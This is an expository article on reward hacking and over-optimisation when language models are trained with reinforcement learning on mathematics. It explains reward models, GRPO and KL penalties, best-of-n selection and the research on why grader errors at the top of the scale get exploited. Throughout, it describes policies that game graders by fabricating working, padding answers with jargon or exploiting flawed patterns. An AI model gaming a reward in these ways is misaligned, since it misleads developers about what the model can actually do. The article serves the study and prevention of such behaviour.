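# Reward hacking and over-optimisation in reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, and the role of reward-model representations

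## Reward models and over-optimisation in mathematics

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Much of language models' skill at mathematics comes from this kind of training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes solutions. A grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring solutions more likely.

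The grader is often another language model, called the reward model. Its scores are a proxy for the gold measure of what people want, which here is a correct solution. The two usually agree, but training favours high scores even where the reward model is wrong. Past some point, scores can keep rising while accuracy stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. One proposed remedy is to make the reward model's internal representations separate sound solutions from unsound ones more finely, which might leave fewer errors for a policy to exploit.

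### One problem through the pipeline

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps each. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Each person gets six. Suppose the policy writes four solutions and a reward model scores each between 0 and 1 (the solutions and scores are illustrative, not data):

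| Solution | Answer | Reward-model score | Advantage from score | Advantage from answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.9 | +1.30 | +1 |
| B: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 0.7 | +0.56 | −1 |
| C: 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 0.4 | −0.56 | +1 |
| D: 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.2 | −1.30 | −1 |

The two advantage columns follow Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

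$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for solutions with a negative advantage. With these scores, the policy moves towards B, which is tidy but wrong, as well as towards A.

The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its advantages from a second network, the value function, which estimates the reward to expect from each point in a solution. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves the cost of it. Both algorithms limit how far one update can go. For each token they take the ratio $\rho_t$ of its new probability to its old one and maximise

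$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

so that once a token's probability has moved by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, moving it further gains nothing.

Clipping restrains single updates. Many small updates can still carry the policy a long way, so developers usually add a penalty on the total drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

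Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal D$, $y$ is a solution generated by the policy $\pi$, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the starting policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own solutions. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when the trained policy favours text that the reference policy would almost never generate. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalised.

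*DeepSeekMath* describes this penalty as the standard defence against over-optimising a reward model. Its GRPO run used about 144,000 questions, with 64 solutions to each sampled question and a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Current models score far higher, but the training recipe is largely unchanged. The penalty is the part most open to dispute. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which rewards only correct answers, omits it to encourage exploration.

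### From hidden state to score

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state or representation. The reward head turns that vector into a score. In the default design that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, the head is one linear layer on the hidden state of the last token:

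$$r_\phi(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a learned vector of the same length and $b$ a constant. The score depends on the solution only through $h$. If a sound solution and a flawed one produce the same hidden state, every possible head gives them the same score, and no amount of work on the head alone will help. Hence the interest in representations.

The usual training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

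$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_c)}+e^{r_\phi(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the chosen and rejected responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one problem doesn't change it. The loss therefore doesn't by itself make scores comparable between problems.

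This loss is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the response they prefer. Much of the work on mathematics keeps the loss, and often the name RLHF, but replaces human preferences with correctness, pairing a chosen solution that reaches the right answer with a rejected one that does not. Contrastive training of representations uses the same pairs. Lambert classes a model trained on them as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and traces much of the confusion over the term "outcome reward model" to papers that train on such pairs.

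An outcome reward model in the stricter sense is trained on individual solutions rather than pairs. It estimates the probability $p$ that a solution ends in the right answer, and its loss on one solution is $-[z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)]$, with $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to make this prediction after every token. It eventually beat a version that predicted only once, at the end. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the model writing the solutions still worked well, and suspected that it was relying on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the argument. Such a verifier can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still have many flaws that a model trained against it could exploit.

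A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human judgements of single steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It did significantly better than outcome supervision and solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems. The meaning of a step score depends on the labels used in training. Some labels record whether the step is correct in itself, and others record how much it contributes to reaching the right final answer (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). The last step of solution B, 80 ÷ 16 = 5, is correct in itself but does not help reach the right final answer.

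With a verifiable reward, the policy receives 1 or 0 from a rule that compares the final answer with the key, or from a proof checker that accepts or rejects a formal proof. Neither check is learned. In the table, checking the final answer reverses the verdict on B and gives C, which adds two unrelated numbers, the same credit as A.

AUROC measures how well a grader distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a perfect grader has an AUROC of 1 and chance gives 0.5. If correctness depends only on the final answer, A and C are correct and B and D are incorrect, which gives four pairs to compare. The reward model ranks the correct solution higher in every pair except C and B, so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. If C instead counts as incorrect because its reasoning is nonsense, the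 same scores give an AUROC of 1, because A outscores the other three.

### Over-optimisation as a measured curve

Reward hacking and over-optimisation are different things, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. Reward hacking is behaviour by the policy, such as padding an answer or inventing a justification, and can be found by reading the outputs. Over-optimisation is a relation between two measurements over the course of optimisation, and can be detected from those measurements alone. It also differs from overfitting. As Lambert points out, an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy improves on a proxy that was the wrong thing to measure.

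*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows both over-optimisation and reward hacking in legal reasoning. It trained a model with GRPO and tested three early checkpoints on 84 held-out examples. The proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.342 to −0.088, while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.440 to 0.333. With 84 examples, the first drop in accuracy could be noise. A comparison of 320 examples before and after training gives stronger evidence of over-optimisation, since 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The reward hacking appeared in the text, which gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words.

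Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the curve carefully. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out a tenth of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The prompts were general instructions, not mathematics.

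They plotted the gold score against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ the divergence follows from $n$ alone: it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. Two formulas fitted the results, with the starting policy's score set to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

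The coefficients differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient of the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs and $\beta$ sets how strongly it then declines. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-$n$ score returns to its starting level at twice its peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$.

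Performance improved smoothly with reward model size. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger divergence. More training data also helped, though every proxy stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

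The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, so it affected the gold score in the same way as ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, however they had reached that loss, and found "some weak evidence" for this. If this held in general, better representations would help only by lowering that loss. To show any further benefit, a study would need to find two reward models with the same held-out loss that behave differently under optimisation.

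Gao and colleagues argue that the gold score falls, rather than levelling off, mostly because the policy produces responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the same explanation for reasoning: as the policy changes, its partial solutions move further from those the reward model has trained on, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

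*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same general pattern in methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, but a plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The logarithmic term is therefore less certain than the overall rise and fall in the gold measure.

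Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws then lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and choosing it produces a divergence of about $\log n$. A divergence limit of $K$ therefore allows a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the square-root climb that Gao and colleagues saw. The amount of data also limits the gain. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about the rest, so the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. By that formula, if data are the binding limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

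The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), although $\log M$ fit nearly as well for that proxy (0.990). The theory explains why gold reward rises and reaches a maximum, but not why it then falls.

Not every flawed proxy produces a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. This proxy gets every value wrong but still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-$n$ under it never does systematic harm. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

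### Why mathematics, and what an answer check misses

The gold measure in these scaling experiments was itself an imperfect model. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the set-up doesn't capture any mismatch between the gold labels and what people intend. Experiments in mathematics can avoid this limitation because most benchmark problems have one right answer, and a short program can compare thousands of solutions with the key using very little compute. An experimenter can train a policy on a reward model's scores, check the answers at every stage, and plot score against accuracy. A year before Gao's paper, Cobbe and colleagues had found over-optimisation by checking answers in this way. Accuracy improved as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They suspected that a wider search finds wrong solutions that the verifier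 scores highly.

Many training problems have answers that can be checked, so they don't need a learned score, and verifiable rewards have become a standard part of training. Liu and colleagues point out that these rewards require a known answer, which rules out new questions and fields without an answer key. They also usually arrive only at the end of a solution, with no indication of which step went wrong. A reward model can score any solution at any step.

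An answer check also does not assess the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) separates final-answer error, the share of wrong answers, from trace error, the share of solutions with faulty reasoning. Rewarding outcomes lowered final-answer error with relatively little labelling, but lowering trace error required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that rewarding answers alone encourages a policy to guess and to fabricate the working. Solution C is a false positive of this kind, and training on the answer check would reinforce it. Experiments that report stable accuracy have therefore usually shown only that the final answers stayed accurate.

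The answer key can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, but one of the three examples they printed has a wrong solution. In it, Tina buys 36 sodas for six people. Three of them drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which comes to 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total drunk and gives 11. A reward based on this key therefore penalises the policy for the correct answer and rewards it for answering 11.

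## How selecting for high scores magnifies grading errors

A reward model can be right about almost every solution and still fail once a search or a training run selects for its highest scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) attributes this to the difference between the average error over ordinary solutions, which benchmarks measure, and the error at the top-scoring solution, on which optimisation depends. The top-scoring solution is likely to be one the reward model overrates, just as the largest of many noisy measurements is usually the largest partly by luck.

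### A worked example

Suppose 30% of a policy's solutions to some problem are correct. Another 0.1% share a flawed pattern, perhaps a confident but invalid appeal to symmetry, and the reward model scores these above everything else. It ranks every correct solution above all the remaining incorrect ones. Only one incorrect solution in 700 outranks a correct one, so the AUROC is $1 - 0.001/0.7 \approx 0.9986$.

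Best-of-$n$ returns a correct solution if the sample contains no flawed solution and at least one correct one. The chance of drawing no flawed solution is $0.999^n$. That includes the cases in which all $n$ solutions are ordinary wrong ones, which have probability $0.699^n$. Subtracting them gives the accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 0.999^n - 0.699^n$$

| $n$ | $0.999^n$ | $0.699^n$ | Accuracy |
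|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.699 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.028 | 96% |
| 16 | 0.984 | 0.003 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.905 | under 0.001 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | under 0.001 | 37% |

At $n=10$, most failures happen because none of the sampled solutions is correct. By $n=100$, practically every failure comes from the flawed pattern. Beyond about 1,200 samples, best-of-$n$ does worse than picking one solution at random, even though the reward model is unchanged.

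A much cruder reward model might recognise half of the correct solutions, put them at the top, and score everything else at random. Its AUROC is only 0.75. Best-of-10 reaches 84%, which is worse than before, but best-of-100 is correct almost every time. The model's errors are all failures to reward correct solutions, and a larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution that it recognises.

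The damage also depends on how hard the problem is. If only 1% of solutions are correct and the flawed pattern still makes up 0.1%, the accuracy of the first reward model never exceeds 72%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly calculates, for checkers that only accept or reject, that the more attempts a policy needs before a solution passes, the likelier that solution is to be wrong. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions and one attempt in 50 passes, about half of the passing solutions are false positives. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions to mathematics problems, the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts, and language models acting as judges underestimated that share.

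### Which scores best-of-n depends on

A formula covers every case of this kind. Let $u$ be the percentile of a solution's score among the policy's own solutions, written as a number from 0 to 1, and let $Q(u)$ be the share of solutions at that percentile that are correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the identity

$$\text{accuracy}(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\; n u^{n-1}\,du .$$

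The factor $nu^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the highest of $n$ random percentiles. In the worked example, $Q$ is 0 for the top 0.001 of scores, 1 for the next 0.3 and 0 below that, so the integral again gives $0.999^n-0.699^n$. At $n=64$, nearly half of the selected solutions come from the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ can change accuracy by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$, which stays small until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. A defect in the top thousandth will therefore barely affect the results of a test with 50 samples per problem. The formula depends only on how the scores are ranked, so stretching or squeezing them without changing their order makes no difference.

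AUROC does matter when $n$ is small. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the reward model's AUROC on that problem is $A$, then going from one sample to two changes accuracy by $p(1-p)(2A-1)$. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this contrast to explain the rise and fall. The first extra samples help whenever a correct solution usually outscores an incorrect one. With many samples, the outcome depends on whether the best-scoring correct solution beats the best-scoring incorrect one. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$, the incorrect solutions catch up at roughly

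$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

Yano and colleagues then scored 10,000 solutions to each problem with six reward models. Correct solutions had the higher mean score in every setting, and incorrect ones usually had the larger variance. This larger variance doesn't necessarily make best-of-$n$ less accurate as $n$ grows, because variance also counts unusually low scores, which best-of-$n$ never selects. Most of the score distributions for solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct were skewed towards low scores. Average accuracy also kept rising. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33% at $n=32$ to 39% at $n=8{,}192$, but on the subset of problems that showed reward hacking it fell from 16% to 5%. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when more sampling does harm on many problems.

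Gui and colleagues found even less harm when they had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no accuracy curve showed a statistically supported fall. A defect like the one in the worked example would have lowered accuracy by about 20 points by $n=256$, so these reward models probably had no defect that large and widespread. The one clear failure came when a reward model was given only the answer, and a change in the prompt format may have caused it. On a public collection of 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code, reward models favoured bad responses at the top of the scale only in code. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where a limit on $n$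 would help. But 32 responses are too few to test the top thousandth, because the defect in the example would lower accuracy by only about one point.

Graders that only pass or fail a solution behave differently, since they cannot rank a flawed solution above a sound one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses best-of-$n$ with such a grader. Rejecting correct solutions slows the gain from sampling but doesn't limit it. Accepting wrong ones caps accuracy at the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If 30% of solutions are correct and the grader accepts all of them plus 5% of the wrong ones, the cap is $0.3/0.335$, or about 90%. Accuracy approaches that figure and stays there, and would fall only if the grader scored wrong solutions above correct ones.

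### Exponential weighting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, but the solution to its usual objective has a similar form. For one problem, the objective with a KL penalty is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y) = \beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

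$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} .$$

The denominator doesn't sum to 1, so we divide it by its sum $Z$ to get a probability distribution, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The objective becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

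For any two solutions this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

A higher score multiplies a solution's probability relative to lower-scoring ones, by a factor that grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. If ordinary wrong solutions in the worked example score 0, correct ones 1 and the flawed pattern 1.5, the best policy at $\beta=0.2$ is correct 95% of the time and has an average score of 1.00. At $\beta=0.1$, accuracy falls to 67% while the average score rises to 1.17. At $\beta=0.05$, accuracy is 1% and the average score is 1.49, because the extra half point makes the flawed pattern far more likely than correct solutions, although it started out 300 times rarer.

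A mistake low on the scale has almost no such effect. Suppose the reward model also gives 0.3 to some wrong solutions that deserve 0, and that these are a tenth of all solutions. At $\beta = 0.1$ they make up about 0.02% of the best policy's output. Their weight grows too, but the weight of solutions scored near 1 grows far faster.

Unlike best-of-$n$, this optimum depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. If the flawed pattern scored 1.1 instead of 1.5, it would not overtake the correct solutions until $\beta$ fell to about 0.018. This is why the literature examines how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty offers no protection when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that larger errors become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward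 while being no more useful than the starting policy. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can bring unlimited real gains. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed.

Gui and colleagues reach a matching result for best-of-$n$, assuming a bounded gold reward and errors independent of it. Selection keeps helping as $n$ grows if the errors are normally distributed, but ends up no better than a random pick if their tails are heavy enough. Without independence, even normal errors can make best-of-$n$ worse than a random pick, for example when scores are noisiest for bad solutions.

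### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turn the exponential weighting into a direct comparison of graders. Let $R$ be the gold reward of a solution drawn from the starting policy. Their Theorem 1 makes two assumptions:

- For every prompt, $R$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
- The proxy is a function of the gold reward, $r = f(R)$, and has the same uniform distribution. The grader may shuffle the scale but may not stretch it.

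The best policy under the proxy then has divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{a}{1-e^{-a}} - 1 + \log\frac{a}{e^{a}-1}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{\beta},$$

and expected gold reward

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du .$$

The divergence doesn't depend on $f$, so a given $\beta$ moves the policy equally far under every grader, and any difference in gold reward between graders comes from the grading. In the integral, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of solutions the grader scores at $u$, and $e^{u/\beta}$ is their weight. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of the scale has 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%.

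Zhang and colleagues compare graders that reverse the order of the best solutions with graders that reverse the order of the worst. The table shows the values their formula gives for several such graders. "Pairs in order" is the share of random pairs that the grader ranks correctly.

| Grader | Pairs in order | Gold reward at $\beta=0.1$ (KL 1.3) | Gold reward at $\beta=0.02$ (KL 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
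| Perfect | 100% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top 10% reversed | 99% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Top 50% reversed | 75% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bottom 50% reversed | 75% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 19% | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The two graders that reverse half of the scale rank the same number of pairs correctly, but one is practically as good as a perfect grader, while the other gets worse as the penalty loosens. At the larger divergence, a grader that ranks 19% of pairs correctly beats one that ranks 99% correctly, because it correctly ranks every pair that includes a response from the best tenth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-scoring responses, and their experiments with written grading rubrics, outside mathematics, also suggest this.

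### How far this carries over to mathematics

Taken literally, the theorem hardly applies to problems with right and wrong answers, because it assumes a uniform gold reward and a reward that is either 0 or 1 is not uniform. The assumption that the proxy is a function of the gold reward is a more serious obstacle. It forces all wrong solutions to receive the same score, whereas reward hacking in mathematics usually involves particular wrong solutions that the grader scores too highly. The same assumption also limits the harm that small defects can do in the theorem. With the top 10% reversed, the gold reward still settles at 0.9 as the penalty approaches zero, because the solutions that the grader overrates are among the best tenth. In the worked example, a defect a hundred times smaller ruins the policy because the overrated solutions are worthless.

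The same weighting works without the assumption that the proxy is a function of the gold reward. If scores are still uniform and $f^{-1}(u)$ is replaced with $Q(u)$, the share of solutions at score $u$ that are correct, the formula gives the accuracy of the best policy. For the worked example, it gives 90% at $\beta=0.01$ and 37% at $\beta=0.001$, the same as best-of-100 and best-of-1,000. They match because, near the top of the scale, the best-of-$n$ weight $nu^{n-1}$ is close to $n e^{-n(1-u)}$, an exponential weight with $\beta = 1/n$. Real reward models don't produce uniform scores, so the correspondence between $\beta$ and $n$ is only rough in practice.

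With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted solution by the same factor. Accepted solutions therefore keep their original proportions relative to each other, and false positives limit accuracy to the same ceiling as in best-of-$n$. Without the penalty, a policy that produces only false positives earns the same reward as one that is always right, because the objective depends only on whether solutions are accepted.

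The analysis so far describes the optimum, but a training run may stop well short of it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study the path that training takes in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. The direct effect of a solution's score on its probability is proportional to that probability, so a very rare solution's probability barely changes at first, however high its score. They prove that errors confined to sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect over any fixed training time, though the outputs must be rarer for the guarantee to hold over longer runs. A flawed pattern can also gain probability when training reinforces similar solutions.

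The same analysis shows that some errors at lower scores matter more than the optimum suggests. If a wrong solution is common and scores above the policy's current average but below a correct solution, training can move the policy towards the wrong solution first and stall there for a long time. Solution B in the cookie problem, which scored 0.7 against 0.9 for the sound solution, is an example.

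### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

Stalling is a problem of speed, and accuracy does not guarantee speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still teach very slowly, because its scores barely differ across the outputs that the policy actually produces. They measure this with the reward variance,

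$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big],$$

which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random samples.

When the variance of the reward is close to zero, so is the gradient of the expected reward. This is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible solution $y$. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, so the squared length of the gradient is $\sum_y \pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$. Probabilities are at most 1, so this sum cannot exceed $\sum_y \pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)^2$, which is the reward variance.

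Razin and colleagues extend this to language models in general. They also show that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly later on. Their first theorem states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance under the starting policy}\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for both the gold reward and the proxy.

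Another theorem shows that, for any starting policy with one logit per output, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward rises arbitrarily slowly. This model gives nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to produce, and its scores differ substantially only for outputs that almost never occur. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair of outputs incorrectly but raises the gold reward quickly, because it scores one good output much higher than all the rest. Since reward variance depends on the policy's own samples, the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another.

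Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on general instructions and used a separate reward model as the gold measure. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from elsewhere. They made a sixth proxy by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
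|---|---|---|
| Five trained proxies | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.26 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. It had a higher correlation, 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy, where accuracy was measured on both kinds of output. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because there were only six and one was deliberately built to combine high accuracy with slow improvement.

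The advantage of the less accurate proxies was temporary. With longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less divergence from the starting policy. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest reward variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the gold reward, because it was inaccurate. High reward variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

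For an answer check in mathematics, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. It is 0.25 when the policy solves a problem half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. At that lower success rate, about half of all GRPO groups of 64 contain no correct solution, so the answer check provides no learning signal for them. A reward model can still give those 64 failures different scores, which speeds up learning if it ranks them accurately.

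GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change its advantages. Low variance can still be a problem, because when the real differences between likely solutions are tiny, dividing by a tiny number magnifies the noise as well as the differences. Razin and colleagues saw the same trends after scaling up the rewards, and give noise in the gradient estimates as a possible reason.

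### Three meanings of finer discrimination

Saying that one reward model "discriminates more finely" than another can mean three things, and a model can improve on one without improving on the others.

A reward model ranks better overall when it puts more random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions in the right order. AUROC measures this overall ranking quality, which determines whether a second sample helps and is what most benchmarks report. The reward model in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.9986, so its overall ranking can barely improve.

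When a reward model makes few errors at the top of its scale, its highest-scored solutions are nearly always correct. The crude reward model with an AUROC of 0.75 makes no errors there. The error rate at the top determines the outcome of heavy selection. Measuring it takes many samples per problem, roughly as many as the optimisation will effectively search through, or samples from a policy that has already trained against the reward model.

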